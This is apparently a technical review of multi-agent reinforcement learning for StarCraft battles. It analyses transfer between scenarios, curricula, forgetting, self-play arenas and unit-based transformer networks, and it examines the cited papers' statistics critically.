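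Each output can also stand for a script, which is a complete way of behaving, such as attacking while standing still or retreating between shots. Portfolio Greedy Search, which Churchill and colleagues tested, chooses scripts by search instead of with a trained network. It first gives every unit the same script, then goes through the units one at a time, tries each script for that unit in a simulated battle, and keeps the best. With 15 units and three scripts, one pass needs about 45 simulations, while testing every combination would take more than 14 million.

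The method won every simulated battle, but its scores in the real game ranged from 94% with Wraiths to 22% with 15 Marines against 16. The simulator ignores collisions between units, which hardly matters for flying units but ruins plans for crowds of Marines. A trained network that picks scripts wouldn't need a simulator, but it could only do what the scripts cover.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning with Adaptive Skill Synthesis* (2025) uses vision-language models that build up skills as they plan, instead of relying on a fixed set of behaviours. The system won 57% of its SMACv2 games between Protoss armies, well ahead of QMIX and MAPPO, but had little success with Zerg armies. Because the system differs from QMIX and MAPPO in nearly every respect, the comparison can't show how much it helps to choose skills instead of single actions.

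*Grid-Wise Control for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Game AI* (Han, Sun et al., 2019) presents GridNet, a method that attaches actions to places instead of units. GridNet lays a grid over the battlefield and records each unit's features in the cell where it stands. A convolutional network reads the whole grid and outputs scores for the possible actions in every cell. Each unit follows the scores for its own cell, and the program ignores the empty cells. The output therefore has the same shape for 5 units as for 50.

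This removes the limit on the number of agents but doesn't solve the problem of choosing a target. In most of Han and colleagues' experiments, each cell has eight move actions and one attack on the nearest enemy. For battles that include flying units, they use a separate attack for each class of enemy, one that gives priority to the nearest ground unit and one that gives priority to the nearest air unit.

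Han and colleagues trained GridNet with five Immortals (Protoss walkers that shoot) on each side, and separately with three Immortals and two Zealots. They then ran both policies in larger battles without further training. The opponents were scripted either to attack the nearest unit or to hit and run. For comparison, the table includes Central-V, an actor-critic method in which each agent acts separately but the critic has central information.

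| Training battle (each side) | Test battle (each side) | GridNet vs attack-nearest | GridNet vs hit-and-run | Central-V vs attack-nearest | Central-V vs hit-and-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Immortals | 10 Immortals | 100% | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| 5 Immortals | 20 Immortals | 100% | 100% | 55% | 49% |
| 3 Immortals, 2 Zealots | 5 Immortals, 5 Zealots | 70% | 87% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 Immortals, 2 Zealots | 10 Immortals, 10 Zealots | 79% | 71% | 2% | 5% |

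GridNet's perfect record in the Immortal battles is the best evidence that a nearest-target policy can transfer to much larger armies. The two armies were equal, and the attack-nearest opponent picked its targets by the same rule as GridNet, so GridNet must have won through better movement and timing. Central-V had the same nine actions and did far worse, so the attack rule alone doesn't make a policy transferable.

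GridNet's advantage may come partly from central control. One network directs every unit using a view of the whole battlefield, which SMAC's rules don't allow. The opponents were also simple scripts, and Han and colleagues didn't test a version with a free choice of targets. The lower win rates with Zealots could reflect a drawback of the attack rule in mixed armies, a different proportion of Zealots, or a harder battle. GridNet also won less often in its own mixed training battle, at a little over 80%, than it did with Immortals alone.

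A convolutional network like GridNet's can produce actions for a map of any size, but a critic with fully connected layers can't handle a change in map size. *Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Lemos, Vieira and colleagues, 2023) solves this with spatial pyramid pooling, a technique from image recognition. It divides the convolutional layers' output into a fixed number of regions and summarises each one. The regions are larger on larger maps, but the critic always receives the same number of values. The best version in the paper used a single four-by-four division.

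Lemos and colleagues tested the method in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a grid, with maps of 8×8, 16×16 and 24×24 cells. They switched to a different map every 100,000 training steps, which would have required a new first layer in the older critic. The same idea could let a critic for SMAC keep its weights during fine-tuning on a larger battlefield. A later version, *Enhancing deep reinforcement learning for scale flexibility in real-time strategy games* (2025), reports better flexibility and efficiency but limitations on very small maps, possibly because the earlier layers shrink a small map so much that little is left to divide into sixteen regions.

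## Transfer between Marine battles and to a mixed army

A network that takes influence maps as input and has a single attack action can be trained on 3m and also run on 8m, 25m or 2s3z. Nipu and colleagues (IEEE Conference on Games, 2023) compared teams that started from a network pretrained in another battle with teams that started from scratch. The pretrained teams earned more reward on average in all nine comparisons. But the teams trained from scratch did poorly for such easy scenarios, and the pretrained teams had more training overall. It's also unclear what skill the pretrained teams carried over.

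### How the teams trained

Nipu and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the actor becomes more likely to repeat an action if the result was better than the critic's estimate. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward that follows the action, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates of future reward before and after it, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward 20 timesteps away counts for 12% of its value with their γ of 0.9, and for 82% with the 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used. The lower setting favours damage a unit can deal soon over a retreat that helps much later.

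The network has no recurrent layer, so its only memory is the previous observation and action in its input. Agents explore by sometimes choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. The exploration rate falls over the first 30,000 timesteps, but the paper gives its starting value as 1 in one place and 0.0001 in another.

Nipu and colleagues ran each experiment 31 times with different random seeds, for 2,000 episodes per run. They first trained teams from scratch on 3m, 8m and 25m, then used the weights of the best model from each scenario as the starting point for training in other scenarios. For 2s3z, they also tried a curriculum that trained a policy on 3m, then 8m, then 2s3z.

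The paper reports a running average of the episode reward throughout and gives no win rates. Its printed reward formula multiplies damage by kills, whereas SMAC adds the two. This is probably a misprint, because the rewards come from SMAC itself.

### Rewards from scratch and after transfer

| Target scenario | Starting point | Average reward | Gain | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | From scratch | 12.37 | | 4.29 | 18.34 |
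| 3m | 8m | 13.57 | 10% | 5.21 | 20 |
| 3m | 25m | 14.84 | 20% | 3.31 | 17.78 |
| 8m | From scratch | 11.74 | | 8.19 | 18.41 |
| 8m | 3m | 17.06 | 45% | 11.50 | 20 |
| 8m | 25m | 12.68 | 8% | 10.95 | 17.80 |
| 25m | From scratch | 8.32 | | 5.16 | 11.90 |
| 25m | 3m | 11.35 | 36% | 4.31 | 13.59 |
| 25m | 8m | 11.76 | 41% | 6.54 | 14.39 |
| 2s3z | From scratch | 8.03 | | 5.68 | 13.61 |
| 2s3z | 3m | 11.13 | 39% | 5.85 | 14.79 |
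| 2s3z | 8m | 11.10 | 38% | 8.91 | 16.19 |
| 2s3z | 3m, then 8m | 13.83 | 72% | 4.93 | 17.20 |

Two of these gains could be due to chance. If the published standard deviations describe the spread among the 31 runs, the from-scratch averages on 3m and 8m each have a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. Transferring from 8m to 3m gains 1.2 points and transferring from 25m to 8m gains 0.9, both less than two standard errors. The other seven gains are too large for this explanation.

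As in the test of map sizes, though, some of the reported standard deviations are impossible. For the move from 3m to 8m, Nipu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.1 and treat such low values as a sign of stability. But 31 runs with a minimum of 11.5, a maximum of 20 and an average of 17.06 must have a standard deviation of at least 1.1. The figures for 2s3z are possible, and there the curriculum looks less stable than training from scratch. It had the highest average, but also the largest standard deviation (4.98) and the lowest minimum.

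Nipu and colleagues attribute the benefit of training on a larger battle before 3m to the larger number of Marines that are learning. Since all units share one network, 2,000 episodes on 25m provide 50,000 individual histories to learn from, compared with 6,000 on 3m. That could explain why the policy from 25m did best on 3m. But the policy from 25m should then also have been the better starting point for 8m, and the policy from 3m beat it there by more than four points.

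The quality of the source policy doesn't explain the pattern either. The best models on 3m and 8m scored 20, while the best on 25m scored only 15.97. Yet the 25m model was a better starting point for 3m than the 8m model was. Each starting point is a single saved network, so some of these differences may be due to chance in which network scored best.

### What the averages imply about winning

SMAC's reward formula limits how much a losing team can score, and this puts a floor under some of the missing win rates. The best possible loss kills every enemy but one and leaves the last almost dead. Its score is just under

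L = 20 × (H + 10(N − 1)) / (H + 10N + 200),

where H is the enemy army's total hit points, including shields, and N is the number of enemies. This gives 8.5 on 3m, 13.4 on 8m and 17.3 on 25m. On 2s3z it is about 15.9, since a Stalker has 160 points of health and shield and a Zealot has 150. If a team's average reward R is above L, the share of games it won must be at least

(R − L) / (20 − L).

On 3m, the team trained from scratch must have won at least 34% of the games included in its average, the team transferred from 8m at least 44%, and the team transferred from 25m at least 55%. On 8m, the team transferred from 3m must have won at least 55%. The other two teams on 8m could have reached their averages without winning a game.

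The same is true of every average on 25m and 2s3z, including the curriculum's 13.83. These teams may well have won some games, but the rewards don't prove it. At about 0.7 points per kill, the rise from 8.32 to 11.76 on 25m means going from 12 kills per game to 17. The teams fought considerably better, though Nipu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not win reliably there.

The percentages also depend on how much reward a bad team earns. In the recorded games that Meng and colleagues used, policies labelled "poor" averaged 6.43 on 8m and 7.69 on 2s3z. The team trained from scratch on 2s3z scored 8.03, barely more than the poor policies, so the 72% gain over it mostly reflects how little that team had learned.

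### A slow start on 8m

The largest gain between Marine battles came from transferring the 3m policy to 8m. The transferred policy did badly at first, which Nipu and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar scenario, and it overtook the others only after about 1,000 episodes, halfway through training.

The result is therefore evidence for fine-tuning, not for zero-shot transfer. The paper gives no score for the saved 3m policy on 8m before training resumed, so the head start is unknown. Training from scratch might have been a better way to reach a modest reward on 8m within about 500 episodes.

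One possible cause is that the scale of the reward changes between scenarios. Killing a Marine earns 3.0 points on 3m but only 1.7 on 8m, and the bonus for winning falls from 11.0 to 6.3. A critic transferred from 3m to 8m along with the actor therefore overestimates the reward for a kill. Until the critic adjusts, ordinary kills earn less than it predicts, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat the actions that led to them.

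A standard remedy for changing reward scales is to rescale the critic's targets using a running average and standard deviation. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* that this never hurt training and often improved the final result considerably. Nobody has tested whether it would remove the slow start on 8m.

Exploration may also hide part of any early advantage from transfer. If the exploration rate is reset to a high value in each new scenario, even a team with a good policy will take many random actions in its first few hundred episodes. This would lower every team's early scores, so it can't explain why the transferred team fell behind the others.

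### Training outside the 2,000 episodes

Every team trained for 2,000 episodes in the target scenario, but the transferred teams had already trained in other scenarios. A policy moved from 3m to 8m trained for 4,000 episodes in total, and the curriculum policy had trained for 6,000 by the end of 2s3z, compared with 2,000 for a team trained from scratch.

This is a fair test of weak transfer, where the training of the source policy isn't counted. But it doesn't show that training on 3m first is a quicker way to learn 8m, because a team trained from scratch on 8m for 4,000 episodes might also have reached an average of 17.

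For the same reason, the curriculum's advantage over direct transfer (13.83 against 11.10 from 8m alone) doesn't show that the order of the scenarios matters. The extra 2,000 episodes alone could explain it. Two controls would help to separate these explanations: one policy that trains for 4,000 episodes on 8m before moving to 2s3z, and another that trains for all 6,000 on 2s3z.

Choosing the best source model also takes extra training. Nipu and colleagues trained 31 teams for 2,000 episodes each, or 62,000 in all, to find the 3m model. Each baseline average includes lucky and unlucky runs, while every transferred run starts from the model produced by the luckiest source run. Someone who trained only one 3m team and transferred it to 8m would probably see a smaller gain, since the average 3m team scored about 12 and the best one scored 20.

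It also means that 31 runs provide less evidence than they seem to. They show how much the result varies by chance during the second stage of training, but not how much it depends on the source model. Five different 3m models with six runs each on 8m would take about the same computing time and be far more informative.

### The baseline for 25m

The baseline for 25m seems to come from the wrong experiment, because it matches the 55×55 run instead of the chosen 37×37 one. A network trained on one grid size can't process another, so the policies transferred from 3m and 8m to 25m must have kept the grid size of their source models. If that was 37×37, the correct baseline is 7.45, not 8.32.

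| Starting point for 25m | Average reward | Gain over 8.32 | Gain over 7.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 11.35 | 36% | 52% |
| 8m | 11.76 | 41% | 58% |

The correction would make the average gains from transfer larger but remove any gain in the best score. The best team trained from scratch with a 37×37 map scored 15.97, while the highest scores after transfer were 13.59 and 14.39.

However, the two sets of results may not use exactly the same measure. On 3m and 8m, the highest score for training from scratch is 20 in the test of map sizes but 18.34 and 18.41 in the transfer comparison, perhaps because the second set is more heavily smoothed. If smoothing lowered 15.97 by a similar amount, it would be about 14.4, the same as the best transferred team's score. But different measures would not explain why all four numbers for 25m are identical to those for 55×55, so a copied row is still the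 most likely explanation.

### How other learners do in these scenarios

All four scenarios are easy for standard methods. The next table shows the best average after transfer alongside the results of MAIDCRL, the research group's earlier convolutional method, and the median win rates Yu and colleagues measured for MAPPO and QMIX.

| Scenario | Best average reward after transfer | MAIDCRL average reward, from scratch | MAPPO win rate | QMIX win rate |
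|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 14.84 | 14.84 | 100% | 97% |
| 8m | 17.06 | 15.65 | 100% | 98% |
| 25m | 11.76 | 12.95 | 100% | 86% |
| 2s3z | 13.83 | 12.14 | 100% | 95% |

*Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) lists expert QMIX datasets with average returns of 19.87 on 3m and 19.78 on 2s3z, close to the maximum of 20. It also lists 14.00 for a "medium" QMIX policy on 3m. Such datasets commonly define a medium policy as one that wins about half as often as the expert, as *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) does. The best transferred average on 3m, 14.84, is therefore roughly equal to the return of a medium QMIX policy.

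The comparison with MAPPO and QMIX is unequal because both trained for up to ten million timesteps, while 2,000 episodes are perhaps 200,000 timesteps. Siddiqua and colleagues later trained from scratch on 3m with the same encoding but a different actor-critic method, and reached an 87% win rate in a million timesteps. The short training therefore probably accounts for much of the low reward.

Transfer also has little room to raise the final level of play in these scenarios, because MAPPO, a standard method, can reach a 100% win rate from random weights. A pretrained network can only get there sooner. The curves of Nipu and colleagues stop long before that point, so the gap between the teams might have closed with more training.

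MAIDCRL is a closer comparison because it also trained for a short time. Without any transfer, it did as well on 3m as the best transferred team and better on 25m. Transferred teams did better than MAIDCRL on 8m, but on 2s3z they did so only with the curriculum. Nipu and colleagues conclude that they improved on their previous approach in overall and peak performance, but these averages support that for only two of the four scenarios. In the other two, the new network did worse than MAIDCRL without pretraining and at best matched it with pretraining.

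The choice of A2C may be part of the problem. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained each agent with PPO, an actor-critic method that clips its updates so that no single one changes the policy too much. Their method won every test game on 3m. When they removed the clipping, which made the method similar to a plain actor-critic method, it did poorly on all six scenarios they tried, and lowering the learning rate didn't fix this.

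Unlike PPO, A2C does not use clipping to limit its updates. Pretraining may therefore have helped so much partly because A2C learned poorly from scratch, and it could help less with PPO. But clipping might also prevent large, harmful updates to a transferred policy in its first episodes, which would make transfer more useful. Repeating the transfer from 3m to 8m with PPO and the same encoding would show which effect is larger.

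### From Marines to Stalkers and Zealots

Nipu and colleagues describe 2s3z as a test of transfer between types of unit, since a policy trained on 3m or 8m has never controlled or fought a Stalker or a Zealot. The two Marine policies gave almost the same result, 11.13 and 11.10, although one had trained in teams of three and the other in teams of eight. Apparently, a policy can learn whatever helped on 2s3z from either Marine battle.

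The habit of attacking whenever an enemy is in range probably transfers from Marines to Zealots. Ellis and colleagues explain that SMAC gives all unit types the same attack range for choosing an action, and that a unit too far away to strike walks up to its target automatically. With nearest-target attack, a Zealot that follows a Marine's habit will therefore approach the closest enemy and fight it, even though Zealots can't shoot from a distance as Marines do.

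This habit alone works well on 2s3z, where the script that sends the whole team at the closest enemy won 90% of its games. Those wins alone guarantee an average reward of at least 18, compared with the curriculum's 13.83. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the script can see enemies that its units can't and the agents' average may include exploratory moves. Even so, a policy that had fully learned this rule from Marines would probably have scored higher than the best team did.

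The experiments can't show whether the policies transferred because of the influence maps or the attack action, because the two always changed together. A network with a padded list of units and a single attack action would also have run in all four scenarios, as would one with influence maps and a padded list of attacks. Testing these two versions alongside the original and a fully padded network would separate the effects, and 3m and 8m would be enough to start with.

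If the padded list transferred just as well with the single attack action, there would be no reason to give the network thousands of map cells. The maps might still help on 25m, where a padded network trained on 3m would have to handle up to 22 more enemies with untrained weights. Their advantage should be smaller on 2s3z, which has only five units a side.

### Policies that see almost nothing

Another weakness of the 2s3z results is that a higher reward does not prove that the encoding describes units well. The blind policies of Ellis and colleagues did well there, although they received only the agent's ID and the timestep.

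Ellis and colleagues still gave the blind policies SMAC's mask of available actions, which blocks attacks on enemies out of range. A policy can therefore give attacks a high score at every timestep, and the mask will block them until an enemy comes into range. The researchers noticed the same effect when designing a harder version of the benchmark, and removed the mask there partly for this reason.

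In a second experiment, they replaced all information about the units with zeros and trained a new network to predict QMIX's value for the whole team. For most of an episode, the new network's error was 5% to 10% of the average value. In a battle that always starts the same way, the time elapsed is nearly enough to predict the remaining reward.

The network of Nipu and colleagues doesn't track time, so it can't replay a memorised sequence of moves, which shouldn't transfer from 3m to 8m anyway. But it does receive a map of the whole battlefield, and every game on 3m starts from the same positions. The network could therefore learn which move goes with each familiar map without learning what the map represents. Those maps would no longer appear on 8m, which is another possible reason for the slow start.

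A simple reactive rule, on the other hand, would transfer under almost any encoding. With a single attack action and the usual mask, an agent can attack when the mask allows it and otherwise wait. Waiting works because SMAC's scripted opponent advances at the start of each game. The rule is the same for 3 Marines, 25 Marines or a mixed army, and it needs no influence map. A pretrained network that had learned little more than this rule would have an advantage over one with random weights.

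Two quick tests would show how much the transferred policies have learned beyond the rule. One is to play the rule itself in all four scenarios and record its reward. The other is to replace the transferred network's maps with zeros, or with maps from a different game, and measure how far the reward falls.

SMACv2 is a stricter test because it randomizes teams and starting positions. Ellis and colleagues found that a blind policy could not learn to play any of its scenarios well. It also has battles of 5, 10 and 20 units a side for each of StarCraft's three races, so researchers could train a policy with 5 units and move it to 10 and then 20. Its units use their real attack ranges, except that melee units have a minimum range of 2. A habit learned with long-range units would therefore no longer automatically suit a Zealot, and a map that leaves out unit types might be a serious handicap.

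## Longer curricula, forgetting and learning opponents

In a 2024 follow-up in IEEE Access, Siddiqua and colleagues extended the curriculum of 3m, 8m and 2s3z to 3s5z and reported win rates, which the 2023 study lacks. The follow-up keeps the 37×37 local map, the MAIM and the single attack on the closest enemy, and adds an experiment in which three policies take turns to train and fight one another. It leaves out 25m, so its battles have at most eight units a side.

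### One policy, four scenarios

The learning algorithm is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a relative of A2C in which several copies of the game run in parallel and update one network. The policy trains for a million steps each on 3m, 8m and 2s3z, in that order, and then for five million on 3s5z, with the weights carried over from each map to the next. Each map starts with an empty experience buffer, so games from earlier maps are not used in later updates.

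For comparison, another policy trains on 3s5z for all eight million steps. Siddiqua and colleagues ran both versions with seven seeds. After every 25 training games, they played 32 test games on each of the four maps, including maps the policy had not yet trained on or was no longer training on.

| Training | Peak on 3m | Peak on 8m | Peak on 2s3z | Peak on 3s5z | Best average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
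| Curriculum | 87% | 68% | 84% | 85% | 80% |
| 3s5z only | 38% | 41% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

The fairest comparison is on 3s5z, where both policies trained for eight million steps in total, including the curriculum policy's earlier training. The curriculum policy finished 13 points ahead despite training for three million fewer steps on 3s5z itself, and it reached 85% soon after starting that scenario. This is better evidence for transfer than the 2023 results, where the transferred teams had two or three times as much training as the teams they beat.

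It's less clear that the Marine battles helped. 2s3z came immediately before 3s5z and has the same unit types, so a policy that spent three million steps on 2s3z and five million on 3s5z might have done just as well. Like the 2023 study, the experiment had no padded network for comparison, so its results can't be attributed to influence maps in particular.

On the other three maps, most of the gap has a simpler cause. The curriculum policy had trained there and the other one hadn't.

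### Zero-shot play after training on 3s5z

For the policy trained only on 3s5z, the win rates on 3m, 8m and 2s3z are zero-shot results for the influence-map encoding. They peaked at 38%, 41% and 50% respectively. These peaks make the policy look better than it usually was, since Siddiqua and colleagues give 15%, 20% and 30% in their discussion. For the curriculum policy, the figures in the discussion match the peaks to within one percentage point.

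Luck could explain much of the difference. At 100 timesteps per game, eight million steps allow about 3,200 rounds of testing. A team that always had a 15% chance of winning would still win at least 12 of its 32 games, or 38%, in about five of those rounds. The four peaks of the 3s5z policy correspond to 12, 13, 16 and 23 wins out of 32, which is consistent with each coming from one round of one run, though this may be a coincidence. Picking the best round also requires test games in the target scenario, which someone using the policy there untested wouldn't have. The lower figures are therefore the better estimate of zero-shot performance.

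The zero-shot results are not impressive. 2s3z is a smaller version of 3s5z, and even the script that attacks the closest enemy wins 90% of its games there. The armies also stayed the same size or shrank in all three tests. Testing on 8m during the 3m stage of the curriculum would measure zero-shot transfer to a larger army, but Siddiqua and colleagues discuss the 8m results only from when training on 8m began.

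A different kind of network, which processes units one by one, has achieved much better zero-shot results on 3m and 8m. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained it on four other Marine battles. It then won 86.5% of its games on 3m and all of them on 8m. This transfer was easier because the network had already trained with Marines.

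### Why earlier skills fade

The curriculum policy's win rate on 3m held steady while it trained on 8m. But after about seven million steps, four million of them on 3s5z, its win rate on 3s5z levelled off and its win rates on the other three maps began to fall. Researchers call this loss of old skills during new training catastrophic forgetting.

A shared input format doesn't prevent this, because it lets the same weights serve every map. Each update made for 3s5z therefore also changes how the team plays 3m. If L₁ is the training loss on 3m and L₂ the loss on 3s5z, a small update of size α on 3s5z changes the loss on 3m by about

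ΔL₁ ≈ −α ∇L₁ · ∇L₂.

Training on 3s5z also helps on 3m when the product of the gradients is positive, which happens when both maps require similar changes to the weights, and it hurts when they require opposite changes. Training on 3s5z doesn't measure L₁, so it can't correct the damage. Perhaps the policy first learned things that help on every map, such as when to approach and shoot, and later learned things that suit only Stalkers and Zealots. That would explain why the forgetting started late, but nobody has tested it.

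Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem in a much simpler game, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They made three versions with the same physics, rewards, actions and input length, but rotated the four numbers that describe the cart and pole differently in each. Networks learned all three versions when trained on them together, but forgot the earlier ones when trained on them in sequence, so neither network size nor input length caused the forgetting. However, the rotation changes what each number means, which an influence map is supposed to avoid.

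The experiments of Yao and colleagues are closer to the case in question. They trained on 5m_vs_6m, 12m, 5m and 8m_vs_9m in turn, with a network that reads a Marine's features the same way in every battle. Ordinary fine-tuning forgot fastest of all the methods they compared. Their own method adds two penalties against forgetting. One of them has the form

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ I_j (θ_j − θ_j,old)², summed over the weights j,

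where θ_j,old is a weight's value after an earlier battle, I_j estimates how much that battle depended on it, and λ sets the strength. Important weights therefore stay near their old values while others can change freely. Without the two penalties, the network forgot its old battles, even though its inputs had kept their meaning.

Yao and colleagues also found that consistent meaning isn't enough, because similar situations can call for different actions in different battles. For example, having three or four Marines focus on two enemies can win 8m_vs_9m but may lose 5m_vs_6m. A policy that learns the right action for a new battle may therefore unlearn the one it needs for an old battle. Their method generates a separate decision layer for each battle. With one ordinary layer for all battles, the network kept its performance on 5m_vs_6m but reached only 59% on 8m_vs_9m, compared with 91%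 for the full method.

Another remedy is to keep training on old experience. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks one after another. PPO forgot after the tasks changed, while SAC, an actor-critic method that learns from a buffer of stored experience, kept its old skills as long as the buffer held enough old samples. A3C normally learns from fresh games, as PPO does, so the equivalent would be mixing some games of 3m and 8m into the 3s5z stage. Mixing in old games may not prevent temporary losses. When Pusch and colleagues kept training on all the old tasks, performance on them still dropped sharply after a new task arrived, then recovered partly or fully.

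Four maps are also a short sequence. On *MEAL*, a benchmark where teams learn up to 100 tasks in a row, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) report failures that don't appear in shorter sequences.

### Three learners in an arena

Siddiqua and colleagues tried to counter the decline by repeating the curriculum. In each cycle, each of three learners trains for a million steps on each of the four maps, then for a million steps against each of the other two learners on a two-player version of 3s5z. A cycle therefore takes 18 million steps, or six million per learner, and four cycles take 72 million, or 24 million per learner.

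The fights are meant to let teams keep improving, since a team that has mastered a fixed opponent has little left to learn from it. SMAC's opponent is simpler than its "very difficult" label suggests. In tests on three maps for *SMAClite*, neither changing the difficulty level nor removing the AI player affected the enemy's behaviour. The enemy units follow a single order in the map file to move to a point and attack whatever they meet on the way.

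The learners in the arena take turns learning. The algorithm updates one learner at a time, against the last saved policy of each opponent. In the first cycle, Learner 1 therefore fights two untrained networks, and Learner 2 fights a trained Learner 1 and an untrained Learner 3. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a known weakness of training against frozen opponents, which is that a learner can overfit to one opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. A common solution is to draw opponents from a pool of past policies, favoring the harder ones. Siddiqua and colleagues load only one saved policy for each opponent.

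A policy that plays as the opponent needs a MAIM in which its own units have the same sign as in training, so Siddiqua and colleagues give it a second map with the sign of every cell reversed. But reversing the signs leaves every unit in the same cell. If the learner always starts on one side of the battlefield and the opponent on the other, the opponent's network receives a map with its own army where only enemies appeared in training. This could matter a lot with a flattened map, because each cell has its own weights. Siddiqua and colleagues don't mention mirroring the map, and without it a learner may be much weaker as an opponent than its win rates indicate.

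The arena also offers little variety in how opponents choose targets. In *SMAC-Hard*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained QMIX and MAPPO on 10m_vs_11m against an opponent that attacks the nearest unit and, separately, one that attacks the weakest. Both methods won all or nearly all of their games within two million steps. When the opponent picked one of the two rules at random, they won only 37% and 39%. A wounded Marine should retreat from an enemy that shoots the nearest unit, but against one that shoots the weakest it should move forward and draw fire away from the others. The three learners all attack the nearest enemy, and the default script mostly does too, so the learners never have to learn to move wounded units forward.

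### Results over four cycles

Siddiqua and colleagues compared these learners with three others that skipped the curriculum and trained only on 3s5z and its two-player version. The table gives each learner's average win rate over the four maps against the built-in AI, at its peak in each cycle.

| Learner | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1, with curriculum | 75% | 82% | 78% | 84% |
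| Learner 2, with curriculum | 80% | 78% | 73% | 79% |
| Learner 3, with curriculum | 83% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Learner 1, without | 53% | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Learner 2, without | 44% | 45% | 45% | 38% |
| Learner 3, without | 51% | 42% | 38% | 54% |

The paper focuses on Learner 1, whose peak rose from 80% to 90% on 3m and from 60% to 73% on 8m. All four of its peaks were lower in the third cycle than in the second, although Siddiqua and colleagues write that they improved with each round of training. The other two learners with the curriculum finished no better than they had started. The average across all three rose from 79% to 82%.

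Chance could produce changes of this size. The three learners were already eight points apart in the first cycle, though they had followed the same curriculum. Learner 1's first peaks on 3m, 8m and 2s3z also differ by five to eight points from those of the single curriculum policy, which had nearly the same training on those maps. Given this variation, even the curriculum's 13-point advantage on 3s5z needs to be replicated.

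If Learner 1 improved, the extra training may be the reason. It trained for three times as many steps as the single curriculum policy, and no control group repeated the curriculum for 24 million steps without the fights. The fights may even have hurt performance against the built-in AI, since win rates dropped at the end of each cycle, when the learners were training against one another. The table also can't show whether repetition stopped the forgetting, because it gives peak win rates, which can occur right after training on a map. Win rates on all four maps at the end of each cycle would show this.

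In the fourth cycle, Learner 1 averaged 84% with the curriculum and 39% without it. Most of that 45-point gap arises because only the learners with the curriculum had trained on three of the four tested maps. On 3s5z, where both groups trained, the gap was 25 points (90% against 65%) in the fourth cycle and 13 in the third. Some of the gap on 3s5z could be transfer from the easier maps, but Siddiqua and colleagues don't state how many steps the learners without the curriculum spent on that map.

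Without the curriculum, Learner 1's zero-shot peak on 3m fell from 55% in the first cycle to 38% in the fourth, and on 8m it fell from 52% to 29%. Its peak on 3s5z was 65% in both cycles, and on 2s3z it stayed between 54% and 63%. Longer training with Stalkers and Zealots apparently made the learner worse with Marines. An encoding's zero-shot performance therefore depends partly on when training stops.

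All these tests used the built-in AI, so they can't show whether fighting other learners made a team more robust. This matters because ordinary SMAC training produces fragile teams. Deng and colleagues trained standard methods against the default opponent for ten million steps, and nearly all of them approached a 100% win rate. Against new scripts, QMIX then won 1% of its games on 3m, 4% on 8m, 5% on 2s3z and 3% on 3s5z, and MAPPO won between 4% and 12% on the same maps. The obvious next step would be to test the arena learners against the same scripts. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another option, a platform where learning algorithms control both armies.

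### Focus fire without a choice of target

Siddiqua and colleagues also watched their best learners play. On 3m, all three Marines shot the same enemy, then moved on to the next. On 8m, the eight Marines divided their fire among four enemies. On 2s3z and 3s5z, the team kept its Stalkers and Zealots apart and killed the enemy Zealots first. They call all of this focus fire and present it as one winning strategy that carried over from map to map.

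The tactics on 3m and 8m are quite different, though. Two Marines need four volleys to kill an enemy at full health, while eight firing together need one. When units always attack the nearest target, they can concentrate fire only through where they stand. Three Marines in a tight group will often have the same nearest enemy, even if they haven't learned to position themselves for it.

The attack rule may also explain why the Zealots died first, since they are usually the nearest targets. On 3s5z, a team trained for *SMAClite* that could choose its targets instead killed the Stalkers first, as they deal more damage per second, and averaged the full return of 20. One could test whether the arena learners had learned to focus fire by counting the attackers on each enemy and comparing the counts with those for a team that simply walks forward and shoots the nearest enemy.

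## Networks that accept any number of units

The main alternative to a fixed-size encoding is a network that accepts any number of units. An entity-based network does this by applying the same weights to each unit separately, combining the results, and scoring an attack on each enemy from that enemy's own features. It keeps each visible unit's health and position as separate numbers, and the agent can still choose which enemy to attack.

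### From 3m to 8m with the same weights

In *UPDeT*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built a network of this kind for SMAC. It is a transformer, a type of network that relates the items in a list, here units, to one another.

The input is SMAC's ordinary observation, cut into one piece per unit. In a battle between Marines, every piece can have five numbers. Each enemy and each teammate has five already, and the agent's own health plus the four numbers about possible moves make five more. That gives 6 pieces in 3m and 16 in 8m. At every timestep, the network goes through four steps:

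1. A shared layer E turns each unit's five numbers into a list of 32, called an embedding: e_j = E(o_j).
2. The network adds one more list of 32 numbers, its memory from the previous timestep.
3. Attention lets each item take in information from all the others. The network multiplies each item by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The new version of item i is a weighted average of all the values.
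4. The result for the agent's own unit gives the values of the six basic actions, and the result for each enemy gives the value of attacking that enemy. The network drops the results for teammates and keeps the new memory for the next timestep.

The formulas for the attention step are

new item i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, with w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d),

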